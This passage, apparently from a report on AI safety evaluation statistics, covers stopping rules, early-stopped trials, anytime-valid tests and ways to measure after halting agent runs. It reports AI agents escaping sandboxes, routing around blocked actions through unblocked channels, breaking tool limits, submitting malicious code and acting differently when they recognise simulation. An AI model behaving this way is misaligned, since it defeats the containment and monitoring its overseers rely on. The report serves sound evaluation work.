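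Littlewood and Wright kept all the evidence instead, and worked out how many clean demands the software should need after the repair. They used a Bayesian method that starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, which lowers each total by one:

| First failure at demand | Clean demands needed after the repair |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

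Repeating the original test is therefore too lenient if the failure came before demand 2,033 and stricter than necessary if it came later.

They were uneasy about the last row, in which failing a test makes the next one easier. They preferred to set a requirement for future performance, such as a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed. This also takes 4,602 demands without a failure at first, but one failure raises the total to 9,229. Even software that failed on the last of those 4,602 demands would then need 4,627 more, so a failure always makes the next test harder.

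Both methods assume that the repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. Littlewood and Wright defend giving no credit for the repair, because nobody knows how much the fault contributed to the overall rate. They admit that their rules are not cautious enough in another respect, because the rules do not model the possibility that a repair introduces a new fault that makes the system much worse.

The problem is more serious for an AI model if the developer repairs it by retraining, which may change its behaviour far beyond the prompt that failed. The earlier clean attempts then come from a different model. An evaluator could discard them but keep the failure as a warning, which means using the first row of the table and requiring 6,634 clean attempts. Repairs to the surrounding system can also fall short, as OpenAI's restrictions on its package store did in July 2026.

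Littlewood and Wright also point out that a system will eventually pass if it can retake the same test indefinitely, even if nobody repairs it. With the 95% test described above, a system with a failure rate of 0.001 has a 5% chance of passing each time, so after 14 tries it is more likely than not to have passed at least once. A reported pass therefore means little unless the report also gives the number of earlier tests.

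The order of the attempts matters too. The reactor's testers found it convenient to run the demands in batches, one type of accident at a time. Littlewood and Wright explain that testers who do this can't stop at the first failure and must finish the planned set and count all the failures, because a different failure might have come first in a random order. The same applies to an evaluator who runs a benchmark one category at a time and wants to use the position of the first failure.

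### Does the reason for stopping matter?

Suppose two evaluators each see their first failure on the 1,000th attempt. One had planned to run exactly 1,000 attempts, while the other had planned to stop at the first failure. Statisticians have long disagreed about whether the two should draw the same conclusion.

The probability of the data is proportional to p(1 − p)^999 under both plans. Under the fixed plan there is an extra factor of 1,000, because the single failure could have come at any of 1,000 positions, but this factor is the same for every p and so doesn't favour one rate over another. According to the *likelihood principle*, the two evaluators therefore have the same evidence about p.

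Frequentist statisticians judge a method by how often it would go wrong if people used it repeatedly, and that depends on the plan for when to stop. If the true failure rate were 0.004, the system would last this long only 1.8% of the time under the plan to stop at the first failure. Under the fixed plan, it would fail at most once in 1,000 attempts 9.1% of the time. At the usual 5% level, only the evaluator who planned to stop at the first failure can therefore rule out a rate of 0.004. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.0030 for that evaluator and 0.0047 for the one with the fixed plan.

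A Bayesian who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely would be 91% confident that the rate is below 0.004. One who starts with more weight on low rates, in proportion to 1/p, where p is the failure rate, would be 98% confident. Neither figure depends on the evaluator's stopping rule, but both depend on the starting assumption, which people may disagree about.

Someone judging a single system can reasonably prefer the Bayesian answer, since it is odd for a plan to change the evidence when it didn't affect what happened. A regulator who certifies many systems has more reason to care about error rates, especially if developers can choose when to stop. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test as data arrive is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

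AISI's optstop tool relies on the Bayesian view. Its developer, Pilditch, cites the *Stopping Rule Principle*, which holds that Bayesian conclusions are valid regardless of the rule that ended data collection. In nine validation settings, the tool would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned trials while changing scores by an average of only 0.006 on a 0-to-1 scale. But in a separate simulation, 94% Bayesian intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. This gap shows that a Bayesian interval may not have the error rate a regulator would expect. It isn't evidence against stopping early, since Pilditch attributes it to limited data.

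The savings are also weak evidence about rare violations, because the lowest score in those nine settings was about 5%. As a safeguard for scores below 1%, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the precision threshold. At the threshold used in the validation, 0.05, an interval from 0 to 0.009 would still be narrow enough to stop, although it contains both 0.001 and 0.008. The safeguard applies only to low scores, so an evaluator looking for rare violations would need to score each violation as 1 to trigger it. If safe behavior scored 1 instead, the average would be near 100%.

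### Medical trials that stopped early

Medical researchers have debated the same issue using real data. They sometimes stop a trial when early results suggest that a treatment works, so that the comparison group doesn't have to go without it. Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 trials that had stopped for this reason with 424 that had not, on the same 63 questions.

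Bassler and colleagues calculated each trial's relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. On average, the relative risk was 0.71 times as high in the stopped trials as in the others. If the other trials found that a treatment reduced risk by 20%, the stopped ones would typically find a reduction of about 43%. The differences were largest in stopped trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. After accounting for the number of events, they found that having a formal stopping rule made no significant difference.

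Several statisticians objected in a set of letters, *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010). Scott Berry, Carlin and Connor argued that the comparison was circular, because trials stop early only if their results are unusually good. They compared it to moving the patients who did well into the treatment group after the trial and then finding that the treatment worked. Goodman, Donald Berry and Wittes added that bias is a property of a procedure, and that looking only at the trials that stopped can't reveal it. They thought leaving stopped trials out of an average would create its own bias.

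Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 teams test the same AI system, which has a failure rate of 0.001, and each team stops at the first failure or after 2,995 clean attempts. About 39 teams will see a failure within 500 attempts. If each of them divides one failure by its number of attempts, it will report a rate of at least 0.002, twice the true rate. But all 100 teams together will see about 95 failures in 95,000 attempts, which gives a rate of about 0.001. A reader with every result can therefore pool them safely, but one who hears only about the tests that failed quickly will think the system is much worse than it is.

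In their reply, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori pointed out that a gap remained even when they compared the stopped trials with an average that included them, though the ratio was then 0.85 instead of 0.71. They argued that, whatever is true of averages in theory, doctors usually see the uncorrected result of a stopped trial. In a later review, *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit* (2013), Bassler, Montori and colleagues maintained that these trials overestimate benefits on average, and that the error can be large when there are few events.

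In the same letters, Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that trials stopped early tend to exaggerate treatment effects, but noted that statisticians know how to correct the estimates. They also saw serious ethical problems in continuing to assign patients to a clearly worse treatment just to measure the difference more precisely. Similarly, an AI evaluator can defend the decision to halt a dangerous test without defending the raw failure rate as an accurate estimate.

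### Evidence that allows stopping at any time

Even Wald's test requires the evaluator to follow a stopping rule chosen in advance. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* warns that the test's guarantee fails for "a team that watches a dashboard and stops when the number looks good". Newer methods, known as *anytime-valid inference*, keep their error guarantees no matter when or why the evaluator stops.

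*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains the idea as a bet against a hypothesis, in a game that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. The bettor's winnings, called an *e-value*, measure the evidence against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, a bettor who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of reaching $20, however long they play.

To show that a system's failure rate is below 0.01, an evaluator can bet against the hypothesis that it is 0.01 or higher. Each clean attempt multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. At a failure rate of exactly 0.01, the average multiplier is

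0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1

so the game is fair, and at higher rates the evaluator loses money on average. A system that never fails brings the total to $20 after 332 attempts. A fixed test with no failures allowed would need 299 attempts, so the freedom to stop at any time costs 33 more in the best case. A failure divides the money by ten, and the evaluator needs about 254 clean attempts to win it back.

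If an incident elsewhere forces the evaluator to stop after 200 clean attempts, they will have about $6. This isn't enough to pass the system, but it is valid evidence, and they can resume from there if the system hasn't changed. A separate bet against the hypothesis that the rate is 0.001 or lower would multiply the money by ten after a failure. Even a failure on the first attempt would leave the evaluator short of $20, so a single failure isn't enough to fail the system.

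For estimates, an evaluator can similarly calculate a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals with one after each attempt. There is a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true value, so the evaluator can stop at any point and report the latest one. However, each is wider than an ordinary interval.

Zhou and colleagues apply betting to audits in which the auditor uses earlier results to decide what to test next. They define a failure mode as a sufficiently common group of inputs on which the system's average score falls below a threshold, so a single wrong answer doesn't establish a failure mode. In a test of software that extracts social information from clinical notes, the threshold was 83% accuracy, and a system at that threshold would still be wrong about one time in six. In simulations with a planted weakness, an auditor who already knew where to look could demonstrate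 it in as few as 15 to 25 observations.

Zhou and colleagues prove that no anytime-valid test can usefully pass a system in such an audit before the auditor has used up a budget chosen in advance. Wald's test can pass a system after 326 clean attempts because it assumes the same failure rate throughout, but an auditor who is still learning where to look may be about to find a weakness. Even after the budget runs out, a pass shows only that this auditor's strategy didn't find a failure mode. In the simulations, auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had one.

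## How can evaluators stop for safety and still measure?

Evaluators can prevent harm and still learn something about what would have happened next. They can block the dangerous action and let the run continue, continue the run in a sealed copy of the environment, start new runs on the same task, or continue a random sample of the halted runs. Each option has drawbacks and adds an assumption.

### When the run has to end

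None of these options justifies continuing a run that could hurt somebody outside the test. Staff should end the run and accept the loss of data if the agent can reach real people or systems, or if they aren't sure that it can't.

Staff have good reason to doubt their containment. In 19 of the 22 incidents that Bouke reviewed, agents had open access to the internet from an environment that was meant to be isolated. We can't infer from these incidents how often isolation fails, because nobody writes a report when it holds. The absence of an alert is also weak evidence of safety. In one case, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026, and the company took 54 days to detect it.

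The hardest case is when the violation is a sandbox escape. If the agent has found a way out, the sandbox can't hold it, so the evaluator can't safely continue the run there. They would have to build stronger containment first and then continue from a saved copy.

### Blocking the action

The mildest intervention is to block the violating action and let the run continue, as AISI's new real-time monitoring can do. Up to the first violation, the log is the same as in a halted run. After that, the evaluator sees whether the agent gives up, returns to its task or tries again. This approach adds the assumption that an agent behaves after a blocked violation as it would have after a successful one.

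One reason to doubt this is that a blocked agent may look for another route. Bouke describes an OpenAI run from May 2026 in which the agent couldn't get material it needed and searched at length for a way to reach it. One forbidden attempt failed, but a write went through on a channel that the environment didn't block. In the study mentioned earlier of coding agents under strict permissions, blocked agents tended to carry on until they ran out of time or produced a wrong solution.

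A block can also remind the agent of the rules. Bouke cites *The Missing Boundary*, in which agents broke their limits in 62% of runs in one set of high-risk tasks. Restoring the original statement of those limits reduced the rate to zero, although the forbidden tools still worked. If a block comes with a message explaining which rule the agent broke, the agent may behave much better for the rest of the run than it would have without the message.

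Some later behaviour depends on the violation succeeding. If AISI had blocked Mythos 5's malicious code submission, it would have learned whether the agent tried again, but not how the agent responds when an outsider exposes the code.

Evaluators also need to be careful about what they count when software blocks forbidden actions. An agent that keeps retrying a blocked bank transfer might make ten attempts, when without the block it might have made one transfer and moved on. If the evaluator counts only successful violations, a perfect block guarantees a score of zero. Among the studies of longer reasoning in Bouke's audit, the one that came closest to complete reporting used software that blocked the prohibited tools, and its agents made no unauthorised tool calls in 840 runs. The agents still probed the rules more often when they reasoned at maximum effort, which a count of violations leaves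 out.

### Continuing in a sealed copy

Evaluators who want to see a violation succeed can let it happen where it does no harm. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a small version of this. When an agent proposes an action, the software carries it out in a copy of the current environment and checks the result against the safety rules. The live environment changes only if the action passes. In one example, the agent proposes to publish a document without removing confidential details, and the disclosure shows up in the copy before anything is published.

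That method tests one action at a time. To learn what would have followed, the evaluator has to keep the copy running and simulate everything the agent could interact with, including other people.

Waymo, a developer of self-driving cars, has done this on a large scale. In early road tests, a trained driver behind the wheel takes over if a situation looks dangerous, so the test of the software often ends just before a possible crash. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations of what would have happened if the drivers had not taken over. The data covered 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, almost all of them driven in 2019 with a trained driver on board.

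The researchers took the version of the software that was driving at the time, gave it the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data, and let it drive on in simulation for a few seconds. They checked whether the simulated car's path crossed anyone else's recorded path. If it did, they replaced the other person's recorded movements with a model of how people brake and swerve, because that person might have avoided the simulated car even though they had no need to avoid the real one.

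| | Actual outcome | Simulated outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts of any kind | 18 | 29 | 47 |
| Contacts severe enough to set off an airbag | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Two of the 29 were real contacts that were worse when simulated without the driver. The other 27 occurred only in simulation. Without the simulations, Waymo would have counted 20 contacts instead of 47 and missed five of the eight most severe outcomes. The worst collision in the data, in which another car turned left across the Waymo vehicle's path, was simulated.

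Counting every takeover as a crash would have been a far bigger mistake in the other direction. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation, which implies over 27,000 takeovers in total. Drivers took over for many reasons, few of which had to do with safety.

Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive". Their models of other road users produce a single response to each situation, but real people vary, and a slightly slower reaction can turn a near miss into a collision. The models also belong to Waymo, so outsiders can't easily check them. *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*, by Victor, Kusano and colleagues, later analysed a million miles of real driving with nobody behind the wheel. It found no reported injuries and two collisions serious enough to compare with a national crash database. It used a different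 threshold for what to count, so its results don't directly test the earlier simulations.

Continuing an AI agent's run this way is much harder. Waymo had to predict a few seconds of steering and braking, whereas the most serious of AISI's July runs lasted hours and depended on what strangers wrote back. The agent may also recognise the simulation and act differently, as we saw in the replays of that incident.

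An evaluator can partly check for this by also copying runs that have not yet had a violation into the simulation. Suppose the agent commits a first violation on 2% of live tool calls but on only 0.5% of simulated ones. The simulation is probably making the agent more cautious, so the agent's simulated behavior after a violation is likely to be milder than it would be live. If the two rates match, the evaluator has some reason to trust the simulation, though it could still fail to reproduce what follows a violation.

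### Starting again on the same task

Evaluators can avoid simulating a violation's consequences by starting a fresh run, which begins before anything has gone wrong. In the earlier 100-run example, halting left about 1,820 of the 5,000 planned attempts unused. The evaluator could keep restarting each halted task from the beginning until it reached its planned 50 attempts. With a violation rate of 2%, this would add about 36 violations to the original 64 and bring the standard error back down from 12% to 10% of the rate.

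Restarting also corrects the distortion from fragile prompts. In the earlier example with 1,000 prompts, if the evaluator restarts every halted prompt until it has had ten attempts, all prompts carry equal weight. We would then expect 1,050 failures in 10,000 attempts, which gives the correct average of 0.105 instead of 0.07.

This assumes that an attempt near the start of a new run is as risky as one late in a long run. If the risk grows with the context, restarting replaces dangerous late attempts with safer early ones, and the estimate will be too low. The evaluator also learns nothing about what follows a violation, no matter how many fresh runs they add.

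### Continuing a random sample

To learn what follows a violation, the evaluator has to let some runs continue, but not all. In the same example, 64 runs have reached a first violation. Suppose the evaluator picks a quarter of them at random, 16 runs, and continues those in containment up to their 50th attempt. If nine more violations occur in those 16 runs, the estimate for all 64 is four times that, or 36. Adding the 64 first violations gives about 100, which is the total we would expect if the evaluator had halted no runs.

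The weighting works because every halted run had a one-in-four chance of continuing. If a run would have had three more violations, the evaluator sees them a quarter of the time and multiplies them by four, counting 12. The rest of the time, the evaluator counts zero. The average is three, the true number. The same is true of every run, so the total is right on average, regardless of the pattern of later violations or whether the runs influence one another's counts.

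The choice of which runs to continue has to be random because staff would otherwise pick runs for reasons connected with what happens next. They might, for example, continue the 16 runs that look safest. If those runs show two more violations, multiplying by four gives an estimate of eight, which is probably too low, and nobody can correct it without knowing how much safer those runs were. If staff pick the most interesting runs instead, the estimate will probably be too high.

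Runs can have different chances of continuing, as long as the evaluator sets and records those chances before continuing any run. For example, the evaluator might give runs that showed signs of deception a one-in-two chance and the others a one-in-eight chance, then count each later violation twice in the first group and eight times in the second. The estimate covers only runs that had some chance of continuing. If ten of the 64 runs are too dangerous to continue even in containment, the evaluator should report that the estimate covers only the other 54.

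The price is more uncertainty. If N runs have halted and the evaluator continues n of them, the standard error of the estimated number of later violations is

N × (s/√n) × √(1 − n/N)

where s is the standard deviation of the number of later violations per run. For the agent in the example, s is about 0.8:

| Runs continued, out of 64 | Each later violation counts as | Extra attempts needed | Standard error, with an expected total of 36 |
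|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1,820 | 0 |
| 32 | 2 | 910 | 6 |
| 16 | 4 | 455 | 11 |
| 8 | 8 | 228 | 17 |
| 4 | 16 | 114 | 25 |

With 16 runs, a 95% interval for the later violations goes from about 14 to 58. That is wide, but we couldn't estimate later violations from any number of halted runs. Earlier we compared three agents with identical halted logs. In 16 continued runs, we would expect about nine more violations from the agent that carries on as before, none from the one that never fails again, and 228 from the one that then fails at half of its attempts. Even with this small sample, we could easily identify the most dangerous agent.

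A random sample gives unreliable estimates when a few runs account for most of the harm. Suppose all 36 later violations would come from a single run. The evaluator would have a three-in-four chance of missing that run and estimating zero, and a one-in-four chance of picking it and estimating 144. The method is still right on average, but an evaluator worried about rare disasters should continue more of the runs and give those that look most dangerous a higher chance of being picked.

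*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) proposes something similar for ordinary use of agents. When an employee stops an agent before it finishes, the company may not know how many steps the task would have taken. It can continue some of these stopped runs in a sandbox, where they can't affect the employee's work, and weight each result by one over the chance that the run would be continued.

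The researchers also show how to reduce the uncertainty by combining the weighted results with a prediction. For the 64 halted runs, the evaluator would first predict how many later violations each would have. Suppose the predictions add up to 30 overall and to seven for the 16 runs that continue, and those 16 runs actually have nine. That is two more than predicted, so the evaluator adds 4 × 2 to the 30 and gets 38. Good predictions keep the corrections small and make the estimate steadier. The estimate is noisier with poor predictions but still right on average, as long as the evaluator makes them before continuing the runs.

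Randomness ensures only that the continued runs are representative. They still take place in containment, so all the doubts about simulation apply to them too.

### Deciding in advance where to spend the attempts

For some questions, evaluators lose nothing by stopping at the first failure, but failures are too rare to wait for. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Freidkin and colleagues, 2025) studies how many times a model can respond to the same prompt before it produces an unsafe answer. With a well-behaved model, that might take around 100 million responses for some prompts, too many for any evaluator to generate. The paper instead calculates a lower bound for each prompt, a number of responses that the model will probably get through safely.

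The researchers start by sampling a few hundred responses to each of many training prompts. They then train a predictor to estimate, from a prompt's text, how many attempts it will take to get the first unsafe response. These predictions may be badly wrong, so the researchers check them on a separate set of prompts. For each prompt, a random draw decides whether the model being evaluated gets enough attempts to test the prediction or none. They weight each tested prompt by the inverse of its chance of selection and estimate how often the first unsafe response comes before the predicted lower bound. Finally, they adjust the predictions to make the bounds as high as possible while keeping that rate at or below, say, 10% of prompts.

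Researchers in a medical study usually have to estimate each patient's chance of dropping out, but here the evaluator sets the limits and so knows the correct weights exactly.

The evaluator also has to set the chance of testing each prompt. Large weights make the estimate unstable, so Davidov and colleagues choose the chances that minimise the average weight within the total budget. Each chance is then proportional to one over the square root of the number of responses the prompt requires, up to a maximum of one. Suppose two prompts require 100 and 400 responses, and the budget is an expected total of 200. Splitting the budget equally would mean always testing the first prompt and testing the second a quarter of the time, for an average weight of 2.5. Testing them with chances of two thirds and one third lowers the average to 2.25, the minimum for this budget.

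The resulting guarantee holds for any language model and any mix of prompts, even if the original predictions are poor. With a chosen level of confidence, at least 90% of new prompts will reach their bounds without an unsafe response, minus a margin of

√[(2γ² + 5)/n × ln(1/δ)]

where γ is the largest weight, n is the number of prompts used for checking and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails.

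In the experiment with real prompts, Davidov and colleagues used 99,442 sentences from a public collection for testing toxicity. A small Llama 3.2 model completed the first half of each sentence, and a classifier judged whether the result was toxic. They used about 19,900 prompts for checking, with a largest weight of 2. With δ at 5%, the margin is 4.4 percentage points, so the method formally guarantees that about 86% of prompts will reach their bounds. In practice, the share stayed close to the intended 90% at every budget they tried. The unadjusted predictions were too cautious, and a simpler method that ignored differences between prompts gave unreliable bounds when the budget was small.

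They also tested the method on 100,000 artificial prompts with known failure rates. For most of these, the chance of an unsafe response was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. For the rest, it was about a hundred times lower. The optimised method again came close to 90%, and its results varied the least over 20 repetitions. The unadjusted predictions did not reach 90%.

The 90% chance is an average over all prompts, so a particular prompt with a bound of 300 may have a lower chance of lasting 300 responses. Failures could be concentrated among the prompts with the highest bounds, and Davidov and colleagues warn against picking out those prompts and relying on their bounds. The method also assumes that responses are independent and that new prompts resemble the old ones, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model's refusals.

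Two members of the team, Feldman and Romano, have since studied multi-turn conversations. *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (2026) presents their method, DAPRO, which allocates the budget dynamically. Lotan and colleagues extended this line of work to tasks that arrive one after another. They estimate an upper bound on the number of steps an agent needs to succeed, and update both the bounds and the chances of selection as results come in.

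Lotan and colleagues tested their method on software repairs, medical searches and instructions that a program could check. The search experiment was repeated ten times, each with 1,000 tasks and an average budget of 25 steps per task. Unadjusted predictions were too low too often. Weighting alone produced unnecessarily high bounds, while the full method produced tighter bounds and came closer to the 90% target. The researchers say the approach could also measure how long agents take to break a rule, but these experiments measured only success. Lotan and colleagues also assume that the program or model judging each step is right, but that judge is often the weakest part of a safety test, as we saw with jailbreaks.

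### What to report

Readers can correct for a halting rule only if they know what it was and how each run ended. Bouke proposes a log with one row per attempt, and most of the items below come from it:

| Item | What the evaluator should state |
|---|---|
| Halting rule | Which event ends a run, and whether it also ends other runs |
| Attempt unit | What counts as one attempt, with the same definition throughout |
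| Budget | The most attempts a run can have, and whether the agent knows this |
| Exposure | The number of attempts actually made, for each model |
| Reason for each ending | Violation, completed task, safe stop, monitor, budget or technical fault |
| Blocked and successful attempts | Separate counts of forbidden actions that failed and that worked |
| After a violation | Whether the run continued, where, and what the agent did |

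The budget matters because it can change which attack looks strongest. *Fair ASR* (2026) compares eight jailbreak methods on five models. One method, PAIR, ranked eighth when each attack could query the target model once, third with five queries and sixth with 100. *MT-JailBench* (2026) recommends that evaluators of multi-turn attacks report and control their budgets, since extra turns and retries let an attacker recover from refusals. If evaluators publish a discovery curve, readers don't have to guess how the budget affected the results. Evaluators should also say what they told the agent about its budget. In 90 of the 102 evaluations that Bouke audited, it was unclear whether the agent knew it.

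Technical faults need their own category. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats a run as censored if it reaches a fixed step limit, but not if it ends because the agent produced output the software couldn't execute, since such output is a sign that the agent was already struggling.

Bouke's log includes details that evaluators could easily overlook. It records whether the agent tried to stop and whether the software let it, and it distinguishes a monitor that only watched from one that ended the run. It also labels runs that shared a task or could exchange information, so that an analyst doesn't treat them as independent. For AISI's July tests, this label would identify the runs that had access to accounts left by earlier agents.

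Here is how an evaluator might report the 100-run example, with 16 halted runs continued in a simulation. All the numbers are invented:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Halting rule | A run ends at its first severe violation; other runs continue |
| Attempts | Tool calls, up to 50 per run; the agent doesn't know the limit |
| How the 100 runs ended | 64 at a violation, 36 at the limit |
| Exposure | 3,180 of 5,000 planned calls |
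| Share of runs with a violation within 50 calls | 64% (95% interval 54% to 73%) |
| Violation rate per call, up to the first | 2.0% (1.5% to 2.6%) |
| Blocked attempts, which did not end runs | 21, in 15 runs |
| After the violation, in 16 randomly chosen runs | 9 more violations, in 7 runs |
| Estimated violations per full run | 1.0 (0.7 to 1.3), if agents behave in the simulation as they do live |
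| Highest severity seen | 3 on a scale of 5; full runs may contain worse |
| Not observed | Any live behaviour after a violation; 1,365 planned calls that never took place, even in simulation |

If the evaluator had not continued any runs, the report should have given violations per full run as "between 0.6 and 18.8", because anywhere from none to all of the 1,820 missing calls could have been violations.
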